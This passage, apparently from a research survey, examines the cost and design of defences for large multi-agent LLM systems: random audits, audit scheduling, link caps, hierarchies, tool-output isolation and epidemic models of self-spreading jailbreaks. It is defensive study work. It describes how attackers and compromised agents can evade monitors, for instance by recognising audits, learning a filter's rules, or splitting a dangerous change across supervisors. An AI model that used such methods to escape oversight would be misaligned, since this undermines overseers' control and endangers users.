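| One gate, each agent's reply checked once | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| One verifier, every message | 15 minutes | 27.5 hours | 116 days |

Giving each agent its own gate shortens the wait, but the total computation still grows quadratically with the number of agents. Checking each reply only once reduces the total as well. This works if agents send the same text to all their neighbours, because ChannelGuard's gate always returns the same verdict for the same text. But longer texts take more time to check. Hossain and colleagues estimate about 78 milliseconds for a minimal set of three gates.

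The gates cut the success rate of attacks in the user's request from 80% to 3% on one open model and from 77% to 10% on the other. But when the attacker reworded the same request, the gates made almost no difference. The success rate went from 63% to 60% on the first model and stayed at 57% on the second. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, though the gates failed against reworded attacks on both models.

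### How many random audits are enough

A defender who cannot predict what an attack looks like can choose agents to audit at random. Suppose a system has n agents, c of them compromised, and the defender audits m different agents. Assume for now that an audit never misses a compromised agent. The first audit picks an honest agent with probability (n − c)/n, the second does so again with probability (n − c − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The chance of catching at least one compromised agent is therefore

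1 − [(n − c)/n] × [(n − c − 1)/(n − 1)] × … × [(n − c − m + 1)/(n − m + 1)]

If a tenth of the agents in a large system are compromised, the chance that an audit of m randomly chosen agents misses all the compromised ones is about 0.9ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 29. If only one of the n agents is compromised, the chance of catching it is m/n, so a 95% chance requires auditing 95% of the agents.

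| Audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the agents compromised | 25 | 29 | 29 |
| Ten agents compromised | 25 | 258 | 2,588 |
| One agent compromised | 95 | 950 | 9,500 |

If the attacker compromises a fixed share of the agents, 29 audits are enough however large the system becomes, so the auditing computation per agent falls towards zero. But if the attacker compromises a fixed number of agents, the number of audits needed grows in proportion to n, as it does when the defender checks every agent.

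When audits sometimes miss compromised agents, the defender needs more audits, but the number still doesn't grow with the number of agents. If an audit catches a compromised agent with probability d, and a share q of the agents is compromised, each audit succeeds with probability qd, and the defender needs about ln(0.05)/ln(1 − qd) audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which concerns audits of companies that run language models for others, gives an extreme example in which a check catches only 1% of dishonest answers. About 3,000 checks still have a 95% chance of exposing a company that cheats on a tenth of its answers, whether it handles a million requests or a billion.

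False alarms are a bigger difficulty. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for full auditing, 29 audits in a system with a tenth of its agents compromised would flag about two compromised agents and three honest ones, and the defender would have to investigate all five. The audits would also miss about 98 of the 100 compromised agents, so they are more useful for detecting that the system has been compromised than for removing the compromised agents.

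Repeating the audits helps catch a single compromised agent that stays active. If the defender audits a fresh random 29 of 1,000 agents in each round, the chance of catching that agent reaches 95% after 102 rounds. This spreads the computation over time, but the agent stays active for 34 rounds on average before an audit finds it, and it needs only one round to merge a line of dangerous code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to auditing whether researchers still understand the work AI systems did for them. If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At lower failure rates, the paper recommends also auditing projects that show signs of risk, while keeping some audits random so that the results can reveal trends.

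The same combination protects a filter against attackers who learn to avoid its rules. In the two-stage auditor, the filter skipped about 5.8 actions per run. Auditing a random 5% of these would add 0.3 audits and perhaps 1,800 tokens per run. If audits never miss, an attacker who had found a way past the rules would have a 95% chance of being caught within 59 harmful actions. That is slow, but without the random audits the defender might never discover the gap.

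Random checks, like random committees, work only if the attacker does not know who was selected. Agents must also be unable to recognise an audit. *Blindfold* (2026) describes a test in which agents sometimes saw a prompt that looked like an audit. When the prompt appeared only during real audits, the estimated limits on the attack rate held 7% of the time. When it appeared at random, whether or not an audit was taking place, the limits always held and the agents attacked less often.

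### Choosing which outputs and links to check

Some outputs deserve more attention because many later steps depend on them. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph in which each output has arrows to the outputs that use it. An output's weight is the number of rounds since its agent's last audit, multiplied by the number of outputs that depend on it, including the output itself. An auditor at a chosen point reads everything that led to that point, back to the previous audit points. The scheduler tries to minimise total exposure, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the unchecked weight behind each one.

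Suppose four outputs A, B, C and D form a chain, and every agent's last audit was one round ago. Their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without an audit, the unchecked weight adds up along the chain to 4, 7, 9 and 10, a total of 30. Auditing A lowers the total to 18, auditing B to 16 and auditing C to 21, so the scheduler picks B. It repeats the comparison to choose each further audit point until the budget runs out.

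In the experiments, a fifth of the agents gave corrupted answers. The table shows the results on 150 reasoning questions. The agents scored 92.0% without an attack and 39.3% under attack with no defence.

| Outputs audited | Accuracy | Audit tokens | Tokens for redoing work | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 740 | 2,840 | 6,900 |
| 40%, at random | 82.0% | 2,140 | 1,760 | 8,010 |
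| 40%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 86.0% | 2,090 | 1,810 | 8,180 |
| All | 89.3% | 5,570 | 940 | 11,310 |

Random placement gave most of the benefit, and careful placement added four percentage points. On an open-ended research task, careful placement made a larger difference, raising the score from 0.821 to 0.902. Auditing 40% of the outputs instead of all of them saved 62% of the audit tokens but only 28% of the total tokens, because the auditors found errors later and the agents had to redo more work. With fewer audits, false alarms on questions without an attack also fell from 12% to under 5%.

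The extra token use seems to grow roughly in proportion to the system's own. With 4, 8 and 16 agents on coordination tasks, defended runs under attack used 128%, 97% and 104% more tokens than undefended runs without an attack. The scheduler uses no tokens, but its computation could grow much faster. If done directly, the comparison covers all pairs of outputs for every candidate and every audit point, which takes about 0.4n⁴ steps for n outputs. This is trivial for 16 outputs, but 1,000 outputs would take about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, or nearly seven minutes per round at a billion steps a second.

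Defenders can rank the links between agents instead of the agents' outputs. *MESA* (Li, Domico et al., 2026) ranks each link by combining its position in the graph with two tests, which measure how much worse the team does on ordinary tasks when the link is removed or its messages are replaced with empty filler. In customer-service teams, the top-ranked 10% of links accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for random links. Ranking by the graph alone reached only 16.9%, so nearly all the improvement came from the tests.

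Those tests are practical only in small systems. A team with 8 links and 20 practice tasks needs 320 runs. A system with 1,000 agents and all possible links would need about 40 million runs, each involving the whole system. The protection was also modest. With detectors on a fifth of the links, placing them by the ranking prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for random placement. An attacker who obtains the ranking can use it to choose an entry point, so Li and colleagues advise treating it as sensitive.

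### Observing fewer stages to find the source of a fault

After a failure, the defender also needs to know where it began. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a factory method for tracing defects through a production line. The adapted method divides a run into stages and models the condition after each stage as a weighted mixture of the previous condition and the new input, plus a possible fault and random noise. The program learns the weights from runs without faults. When a run fails, it searches for the fault whose predicted effects on later stages best match what happened.

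To save observation, AgentSoV selects a limited set of stages that together distinguish the possible faults. Each stage ℓ has an information matrix I(ℓ), which describes how clearly its output reveals each fault. The program looks for the set, within the budget, that maximises

log det (sum of I(ℓ) over the chosen stages + ηI)

where det is the determinant, I the identity matrix and η a small positive number. Suppose there are two possible faults and η is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Stages 1 and 2 both reveal the first fault with strength 4, and stage 3 reveals the second with strength 1. Observing stages 1 and 2 gives a determinant of (4 + 4 + 1) × 1 = 9, while stages 1 and 3 give (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 10. The criterion prefers stages 1 and 3, even though stage 3 is the least informative by itself, because stage 2 mostly repeats what stage 1 has revealed.

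The accuracy lost by observing fewer stages varied with the system. In Magentic-One, where a coordinator directs specialists, observing 10% of the stages was as accurate as observing all of them. In BFCL, a benchmark in which one agent makes a chain of tool calls, accuracy improved when more stages were observed. Even with full observation, AgentSoV identified the exact faulty step in only 39.3% of failed Magentic-One runs and 37.5% of failed BFCL runs. It was still more accurate than the other methods tested, including GPT-5.5 reading the whole record. It took 0.024 seconds per BFCL run on one processor thread and used no tokens.

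Observing more did not always help. Hiding the web-browsing agent's outputs in Magentic-One greatly reduced accuracy, while hiding either of two agents in another benchmark improved it. All the faults were either mistakes or deliberately inserted by researchers. The experiments do not cover an attacker who knows which stages the defender observes and tries to make the damage look as if it came from elsewhere.

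Trying every possible set of points is infeasible in a large system, but choosing one point at a time, as BRA-Audit does, takes far fewer trials. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) studies a related problem, where to place a few strong correcting agents among many weak ones. It proves that a version of this step-by-step method that accounts for each corrector's price achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest error reduction possible within the budget. The theorem applies to errors that spread according to the paper's model, but it does not cover an attacker who responds to the placement.

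### One record for many checks

Companies often have several rules to check, and they add new ones after an incident. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each agent's full record once and write a ledger, a factual summary of about 1,100 tokens. This model is not given the rules that will be checked later. To check each rule, another model reads only the ledger.

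On a benchmark of agents that sometimes carry out a hidden harmful task, checking each rule by rereading the full record took about 30,000 tokens. Writing the ledger took about 32,000 tokens, and checking each rule against it took 2,100. The ledger therefore uses more tokens in total than rereading when there is only one rule, but fewer when there are two or more.

| Tokens per agent record | 1 rule | 2 rules | 8 rules | 100 rules |
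|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the record | 30,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 3 million |
| Writing and reading a ledger | 34,000 | 36,000 | 49,000 | 242,000 |

The token counts in both rows grow linearly with the number of agents. The ledger reduces the tokens needed to check each further rule, from 30 million to 2.1 million for 1,000 stored records. If all the rules are known in advance, a model can check them together in one reading, which removes most of the ledger's advantage.

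When checking recorded actions, the same model did at least as well with the shorter ledgers as with full records on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. It did worse with ledgers when the evidence lay in long files or in the content of a message. Some ledgers also left out who had taken an action, which would be a serious fault in a record of many agents. Repeating the checks cannot recover a fact that the ledger omits, and Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the full records. They did not test agents that try to mislead the ledger's writer.

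### Savings that weaken a worst-case guarantee

A language-model auditor offers only statistical assurance even when it reads everything, so auditing less only lowers the probability of catching a violation. A monitor that reliably enforces a proven policy blocks every forbidden action if it checks every action, so checking only some of them gives up a guarantee. Running several copies of the monitor in parallel preserves that guarantee, as does reusing a verdict for identical text when the verdict depends only on the text.

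A filter in front of the monitor preserves the guarantee only if it provably forwards every action that might break the policy. The two-stage auditor's starting rule came close to meeting this condition for policies about changing data or sending it out, but it avoided less than a fifth of the audits. The tuned rules avoided far more but have no such proof. Random audits can miss an attack, but the calculated probability of catching an attacker holds however unusual the attack is, as long as the attacker cannot predict or recognise the audits.

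Monitoring only chosen points can keep the full guarantee if every route to a protected action passes through one of them. In the coding team, a reliable check just before each merge would cover every way bad code could reach the product, whichever agents had passed it along. Unlike checking r-robustness, finding the smallest set of points that blocks every route in a known graph takes polynomial time with standard algorithms. The rankings in *MESA* and AgentSoV do not require the chosen points to block every route, so they do not provide this guarantee. The guarantee would also fail if an unrecorded route, such as a shared file, bypassed the chosen points.

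A ledger weakens any guarantee that depends on facts its writer might leave out. For rules about tool calls, a script that copies every call and its arguments avoids this problem. In one customer-service benchmark, such a script was more accurate than the ledger on rules about single actions, but no better than chance on rules that combined several facts.

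## Experiments with restricted communication and isolated agents

A designer can also build a system with fewer links to check. If no agent has more than d links, n agents have at most nd/2 of them, because each link joins two agents. With d = 5, a system of 1,000 agents has at most 2,500 links instead of 499,500. If each agent uses 20,000 tokens for its own work and checking a link takes 200 tokens, the overhead is at most 2.5% however many agents there are. Isolation also limits what agents may send over a link, for instance by letting an agent return a date or a price but not a paragraph of text. Both methods can keep the computation needed for defence roughly proportional to the number of agents, but they also reduce the number of agents that could notice an attack.

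Limiting each agent's links also slows an attack. With five links per agent, a message from one compromised agent can reach at most 5 others in the first round, 25 by the second and 105 by the third. In a complete graph, where every agent can write to every other, the message can reach all 999 others in the first round.

### A budget for each agent's links

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cap on teams in which some agents turned malicious partway through a task. The agents answered exam questions over four rounds, and the malicious ones began arguing for a wrong answer in the third or fourth. TodyComm builds a new communication graph for each round after the first, whereas the detectors described earlier cut links only after flagging a suspect. A small neural network gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, based on what the agent and its neighbours have written.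 A program drops agents with low scores and values each possible link at the product of the two agents' scores. It then adds links in order of value, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed an agent's budget. With a budget of 3, an agent can receive messages from at most three others and send them to at most three.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, on multiple-choice questions.

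| Agents | Compromised | Budget | Accuracy | Tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 (67%) | 1 | 70.6% | 397 |
| 10 | 6 (60%) | 3 | 67.3% | 429 |
| 15 | 9 (60%) | 5 | 68.0% | 460 |
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 5 | 68.6% | 469 |
| 15 | 11 (73%) | 3 | 61.4% | 440 |
| 20 | 16 (80%) | 3 | 54.9% | 443 |

Going from 6 agents to 20 raised the tokens per agent by only 18%, so the total grew slightly faster than the number of agents. Part of the 18% increase came from raising the budget from 1 to 5. With the budget fixed at 3, going from 10 agents to 20 raised the tokens per agent by 3%. But each of those teams had only four honest members, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.9% as the number of attackers rose from 6 to 16.

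In a complete graph of six agents, four of them compromised, accuracy was 41.4% and each agent used 749 tokens per round. TodyComm was therefore much more accurate with about half the tokens. Its budget protected the honest agents, but the team of six still got 70.6% of the questions right, the same as a single agent working alone and not under attack.

TodyComm also worked with more compromised agents than any agreement protocol can withstand, but it offers only statistical assurance. In the tests, the attackers behaved honestly for at least two rounds and did not try to keep their scores high. Training the network requires questions with known answers.

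A cap on connections works only if it covers every channel between agents. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) let each agent hand its work to one of at most three successors and share only a short summary. As the number of agents rose from one to seven, cost grew roughly in proportion, and accuracy was highest with five. The study did not test attacks, but every agent also read the summaries of all the agents before it, so an agent compromised early could influence every later agent. If each agent acts once, seven agents read 21 summaries in total, and 1,000 agents would read 499,500.

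### Supervising a thousand workers in groups of ten

A hierarchy applies the same cap to oversight. Suppose a company divides 1,000 workers into groups of ten and gives each group a supervisor. Ten second-level supervisors each oversee ten of those supervisors, and one agent at the top oversees the second level. This takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 supervisors. Each round, every supervisor checks each agent directly below it once, for a total of 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 checks. With n workers in groups of g, the number of checks stays below ng/(g − 1), so it grows linearly with n.

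The damage from one compromised supervisor depends on its level:

| Level | Supervisors | Workers exposed if one supervisor is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 100 |
| Top | 1 | 1,000 |

A compromised second-level supervisor can pass bad instructions down to 100 workers, or hide what those workers are doing from the agent at the top. Larger groups increase this risk and remove few checks. With groups of 100, the company would need 11 supervisors, but the number of checks would fall only from 1,110 to 1,010, and a compromised first-level supervisor could affect 100 workers.

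Only 11 of the 111 supervisors can expose 100 workers or more, so the company can protect those 11 more heavily without adding many agents. Replacing each with a panel of five agents that vote, ideally running different models, would add 44 agents.

### Experiments disagree about the safest shape

Researchers have compared chains, hierarchies, complete graphs and stars, where all messages pass through a central hub, and their rankings differ.

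Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, put one attacker in a team of six agents that discussed questions for ten rounds. The attacker argued for the same wrong answer throughout. They measured the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the honest agents all answered correctly without an attacker. Averaged over six models, this attack success rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star network, 33% in a complete graph and 24% with the attacker at an outer point of the star.

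They explain the order with a model from the social sciences. Each agent's new belief is a weighted average of its original belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. If the attacker is at the hub, an outer agent's belief eventually settles at

(1 − ψ) × its own original belief + ψ × the attacker's belief

where ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily other agents sway it. The attacker's share of the group's average belief is then 1/n + ψ(n − 1)/n, which approaches ψ as the team grows. Elsewhere in the graph, the attacker has to compete with honest agents for attention. The table gives its share for ψ = 0.5 when every agent pays equal attention to all its neighbours.

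| Attacker's share of the group's belief | 6 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| Complete graph | 31% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Outer point of a star | 23% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

In this model, adding honest agents weakens a single attacker unless that attacker controls the hub. But if the attacker is persuasive enough to keep a tenth of everyone's attention in a complete graph, its share stays at about 9% no matter how large the team gets. A coalition that makes up a tenth of the team has a similar effect. The model matched the agents' reported beliefs well, but the experiments used at most eight agents.

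Hubs were also the weakest points in simulations of 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how many agents had to insist on the other word to change the population's choice. In the graph where the number of links per agent varied most, the median was 3% of the population when these agents were placed at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were placed at the positions with the fewest links. For most of the models tested, the population's choice was harder to overturn in complete graphs than in sparse ones.

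Densely linked teams also did well when Li and colleagues, who developed the MESA ranking of links, corrupted the messages on one link at a time. In customer-service teams, about 35% of these attacks turned a correct outcome into a wrong one in a chain, compared with 10% in a complete graph. This comparison favours the complete graph, because one link is a quarter of the links in a five-agent chain but only a twentieth of those in a complete graph. Only about 7% of attacks succeeded when all the agents knew the whole question and debated it. The customer-service agents could not easily spot a false message, because each knew facts that the others did not.

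The ranking changed from task to task when the attacker was the user. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of uncompromised agents that a malicious user asked to carry out harmful tasks in a web browser, in code or on a desktop computer. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, now an old model, completed.

| | Browser | Code | Desktop |
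|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Complete graph, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest arrangement for browser tasks but the safest team arrangement for coding and desktop tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the browser specialists in a star saw only small instructions, such as which button to click, while those in the complete graph saw the whole request and could refuse it. In the coding chain, the agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program in turn, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop differences are weak evidence because there were only 44 tasks, and the results for the star and the complete graph differed by two tasks.

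Using a better-trained model can matter more than how the agents are arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement.

Hierarchies have done well against one kind of harm and badly against another. In early experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5 points in a hierarchy, 10.5 in a flat team and 23.7 in a chain, probably because an agent at the top of the hierarchy could compare several answers to the same subtask. But in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a seven-agent hierarchy was the worst structure for keeping secrets, exposing them to unauthorized agents in up to 52.2% of cases. Exposure did not rise steadily with the number of agents, and in one condition four agents communicating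 as equals leaked more than seven did.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the attacker controls and what the defender is trying to protect. *SoK* similarly concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model, the agents' roles and the property being protected. Results were most consistent for the chain, which did worst in the customer-service, coding and desktop tests and in the 2024 experiments. For the other shapes, a developer would have to test the planned system against the attacks it is likely to face.

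### Keeping tool output in separate workers

Even with few links, a worker that reads a poisoned web page can pass the attacker's text to its supervisor. *AgentSys* reduces this risk by giving each tool call its own short-lived worker:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address, before seeing any output.
2. A new worker reads the output. It cannot see the user's request or the main agent's memory.
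3. The worker fills in the fields and returns them. Ordinary code rejects the result if it is not structured data, and the rest of the output never reaches the main agent.
4. If the worker tries to issue a command, meaning a call that could change something or send something out, a language model called the validator first decides whether the command fits the user's request. The validator sees the request and a list of tool calls, but no tool output. Calls that only read information need no check.
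5. If the validator refuses, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

An undefended agent keeps all tool output in its memory and rereads it at every later step. In undefended runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time if the planted instruction arrived with the first call, 15% with the second and 6% with the third. Isolation removes the advantage of attacking early because the worker's memory disappears when the worker finishes. Isolation may also make recovery easier. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that undoing an attack is much harder once it has spread through links and shared memory.

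The paper compares AgentSys with ten other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini, another old model. Among the defences whose token use it also reports, CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT control the system around the model, as AgentSys does. CaMeL sends untrusted text to a second model that cannot use tools and returns only structured results that pass a policy check. Progent applies a policy to each tool call. DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance and uses a validator to approve changes. The paper's defence-quality score is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack, multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

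| Defence | Tokens | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Defence quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 million | 63.5% | 30.7% | 44.1 |
| DRIFT | 2.37 million | 58.5% | 1.3% | 57.7 |
| Progent | 2.60 million | 63.4% | 7.2% | 58.9 |
| AgentSys | 3.25 million | 64.4% | 0.8% | 63.9 |
| CaMeL | 6.09 million | 30.0% | 0% | 30.0 |

AgentSys has the highest quality score but uses about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. CaMeL stopped every attack but scores lower than the undefended agent because it completed fewer than half as many tasks. A bank that would lose far more from one successful attack than from several unfinished tasks might reasonably prefer CaMeL.

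Isolation contributed more to AgentSys's security than its checks did. With isolation alone, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, and 8.6% succeeded with the checks but no isolation. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work, raising the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 56.1% to 64.4%. An attacker can still hide an instruction inside a permitted text field, such as a name. When another language model repeatedly refined the attack, the success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking tasks.

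AgentDojo tests how well a single agent handles poisoned tool output, so the results do not show how well AgentSys would protect a team of agents that exchange messages, or how its token use would grow in such a team.

### A cost that follows commands

The number of validator checks in AgentSys depends on how many commands its workers try to issue. If each of n agents has m commands that need checking and each check uses c tokens, the checks use nmc tokens in total. With 1,000 agents, five commands each and 500 tokens per check, the total is 2.5 million. With 10,000 agents, it is 25 million, which is ten times as many tokens for about a hundred times as many pairs of agents. The separate workers also use tokens, but the number of workers depends on how many tool calls the agents make. As long as each agent does about the same amount of work, the percentage overhead stays about the same as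 agents are added.

This holds only if each check stays short. The validator reads a list of earlier calls, and if every agent keeps its own list, the list's length depends on a single task. If 1,000 agents shared one list, the last of their 5,000 checks would read about 5,000 entries, and the total number of entries read would grow with the square of the number of agents.

Messages between agents can also bring back quadratic growth. A cautious designer would treat each message from another agent like text from a web page and give it to a separate worker. If 1,000 agents all messaged each other, this would take 999,000 workers per round. Limiting each agent to five incoming messages per round would reduce that to at most 5,000. With isolation, the number of workers therefore grows linearly with the number of agents only if there is a cap on how many messages each agent receives.

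### What fewer links give up

Restricting communication can remove useful messages along with harmful ones. On medical exam questions with two of six agents compromised, TodyComm answered 61% correctly, while two methods that keep the same communication graph during a task answered about 67% correctly. Isolation can also hide the context an agent needs to recognise a harmful request. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, splitting one agent's tools between two specialists raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 10% to 38%. AgentSys partly avoids this problem because its main agent and validator both see the user's request.

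Sharing more information had mixed effects on safety. When all the coding agents could read the full history, the share of harmful tasks completed fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the complete graph but rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star.

A hierarchy also depends on its supervisors staying available. If each of the 111 supervisors fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a given worker can reach the top 97% of the time, but all 111 are working only 33% of the time. Giving every supervisor a backup would require another 111 agents and would keep every position covered about 99% of the time. A tree is only 1-robust, so the W-MSR filter cannot protect it against even one compromised neighbour. The minimal robust graphs described earlier need far more links than a tree.

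Coalitions that cross group boundaries are harder to detect. If two of the 1,000 workers are compromised at random, the chance that they share a first-level supervisor is 9/999, or 0.9%. In about 90% of cases, only the agent at the top oversees both, and it sees only what ten second-level supervisors report. Two workers could each add half of a dangerous change without any supervisor reading both halves. If the groups were reshuffled every round, it would take about 330 rounds to reach a 95% chance that the two had shared a first-level supervisor at least once.

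Dense links offer more chances to catch such an attack. If each neighbour has an independent 20% chance of noticing a bad message, the chance that at least one notices is 49% with three neighbours and 89% with ten. The gain is smaller if the neighbours run the same model and tend to miss the same messages. More neighbours can also help an automated detector. Miao and colleagues found that misleading instructions were harder to contain in sparse, chain-like graphs than in stars or trees, because neighbours supplied weaker evidence about which agents were compromised.

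A designer can link most agents sparsely and use dense links only among the agents that approve important commands. Ten reviewers who all communicate with one another have 45 links, whether they review changes from 100 workers or 10,000. They must still read every change, so their work grows with the number of changes but not with the number of pairs of workers. This design would make the reviewers the attacker's main target.

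## Simulations of attack and defence in large populations

Experiments with language-model agents rarely involve more than 20 agents, and the tests of graph-based detectors stopped at 80. The main reason is the number of tokens that larger experiments use. If each agent uses 20,000 tokens for its own work, one run with 1,000 agents uses 20 million. Comparing five defences over 36 runs each would take 3.6 billion tokens, compared with 25 million for a team of seven. To study larger populations, some researchers therefore replace the agents with an equation, while others run small models with short memories or give the agents one brief task. The results show how fast an attack could spread and how a defence's computation grows.

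### Doubling every round

An infected agent is a compromised agent whose messages can compromise others. If each infected agent infects one more in every round, the number of infected agents doubles each round. Starting from one, it reaches about 1,000 after 10 rounds and about a million after 20, so making the system a thousand times larger delays the attacker by only about ten rounds.

Suppose infections double each round, and a defender scans 100 random agents per round and cleans any that are infected. Among 1,000 agents, this removes a tenth of the infections, so their number grows 1.8-fold per round. Among a million agents, it removes one infection in 10,000.

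| | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until all are infected, no defence | 10 | 20 |
| Rounds until all are infected, 100 scans per round | 12 | 20 |
| Scans per round needed to stop the growth | 500 | 500,000 |
| Infected agents by the time 100 scans per round have a 95% chance of finding one | 16 | about 16,000 |

The last row is encouraging because, in both systems, the defender probably learns of the attack when 1.6% of the agents are infected, six rounds before it would reach everyone. A fixed number of scans can therefore detect an attack in a system of any size, as with random audits. Cleaning up, however, takes work in proportion to the number of agents, so the defender would do better to use those six rounds to stop the agents' messages.

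Infected agents may also recover, for instance when the harmful content drops out of a limited memory. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, modelled this for agents that chat in random pairs. In each round, half the agents ask a question and the other half answer. An infected questioner infects its partner with probability β, and each infected agent recovers with probability γ. If c is the infected share of the population, its expected change in one round is

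βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

While c is small, 1 − c is close to 1, so the infection grows only if β is greater than 2γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75% of the agents. If a defence raises γ to 0.4, the infection dies out. This threshold does not depend on the number of agents, n, which affects only how long the infection takes to spread. That time grows with the logarithm of n.

In the same 2024 study, Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents. They altered a picture so that an agent would choose it from its album, ask a harmful question about it and pass it on. Almost all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computation, they started with the picture in 1,024 albums. By their formula, starting with a single infected agent would have added at least 14 rounds. All the agents ran the same small model, now long out of date. This kept the computation manageable,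 since each round took 1.5 million model calls, but it also helped the attacker, because a picture that worked on one agent worked on all of them.

### How many agents one message reaches

Language-model agents can also communicate in groups larger than two. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), which studies agents that trade on financial markets, uses a simpler threshold for the early phase of an attack. If an infected agent's message reaches k others and infects each with probability p, the attack grows when k × p is greater than 1. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k rises with the number of agents. Even for the most resistant model in the study, k × p exceeded 1 once there were more than ten agents, which implies that p was roughly 10% for that model.

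The study recommends limiting how many agents one message can reach, which keeps k fixed as the system grows. If p = 10% and each infected agent has at most five recipients in total, it infects at most 0.5 others on average. The expected outbreak is then at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two agents, whether the system has a thousand agents or a million.

A limit per round is much weaker if agents stay infected for long. *AgentWorm* (2026) projected the spread of a self-copying attack with an equation instead of running a large population. Each agent had five contacts per cycle, and 5% of infections cleared in each cycle, so an infected agent had about 100 chances to pass the attack on. The projected spread was 21 to 32 times the threshold for an attack to keep spreading, which would leave 95% to 97% of the agents infected. By the same equation, stopping the attack would require clearing 66%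 to 81% of infections in every cycle.

These projections treat all agents as alike. In the simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected one another through what they stored and shared, and a few did most of the spreading. The top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. Total infections grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially because the attack ran out of uninfected agents. Agents typically passed the infection on ten time steps after catching it, mostly because of how often the schedule gave each agent a turn. A designer could therefore slow an attack by giving agents turns less often, but this would also slow their ordinary work.

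The rates often come from very small tests. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted its infection model to systems of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each communication graph and a meaningless codeword in place of an attack. Such data can hardly distinguish an average of 0.9 new infections per infected agent from an average of 1.1, but the difference matters in a large population. An outbreak reaches ten agents on average at 0.9, while at 1.1 an outbreak that survives its first few rounds reaches about 18% of a well-mixed population, or 180,000 agents out of a million, even if no agent can be infected twice.

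### A cure that spreads like the attack

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that meets their threshold. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed one that runs on only a few agents. A language model inspects each defended agent's answers. If it finds a harmful answer, the defence alters either the picture responsible or a harmless picture so that agents will choose the altered picture over the attacker's. Other agents then pass on this picture, the cure, in their ordinary chats. Wu and colleagues proved that, in their infection model, the attack eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones.

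They tested this on 128 agents, four of them defended, with several versions of the attack.

| | No defence | Cowpox on 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |
| Highest share misbehaving in one round | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Misbehaving in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |

Cowpox therefore helps a system recover from infection rather than preventing it. If an agent merges dangerous code in round 20, the damage is done before the cure arrives. Defending 16 agents instead of four lowered the peak infection rate to about 40%.

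The computation for inspection depends on the number of defended agents, so four inspectors would use no more in a system of a million agents than in one of 128. They would protect the larger system less well, because the cure starts with a single copy and, in paired chats, the number of copies can grow at most 1.5-fold per round. Going from 128 agents to a million would therefore add about 22 rounds in which most agents stay infected. Keeping about 3% of the agents defended would avoid this delay but require 31,250 inspectors. The total computation for inspection would then grow linearly with the number of agents, at about a thirtieth of what it would take to inspect everyone.

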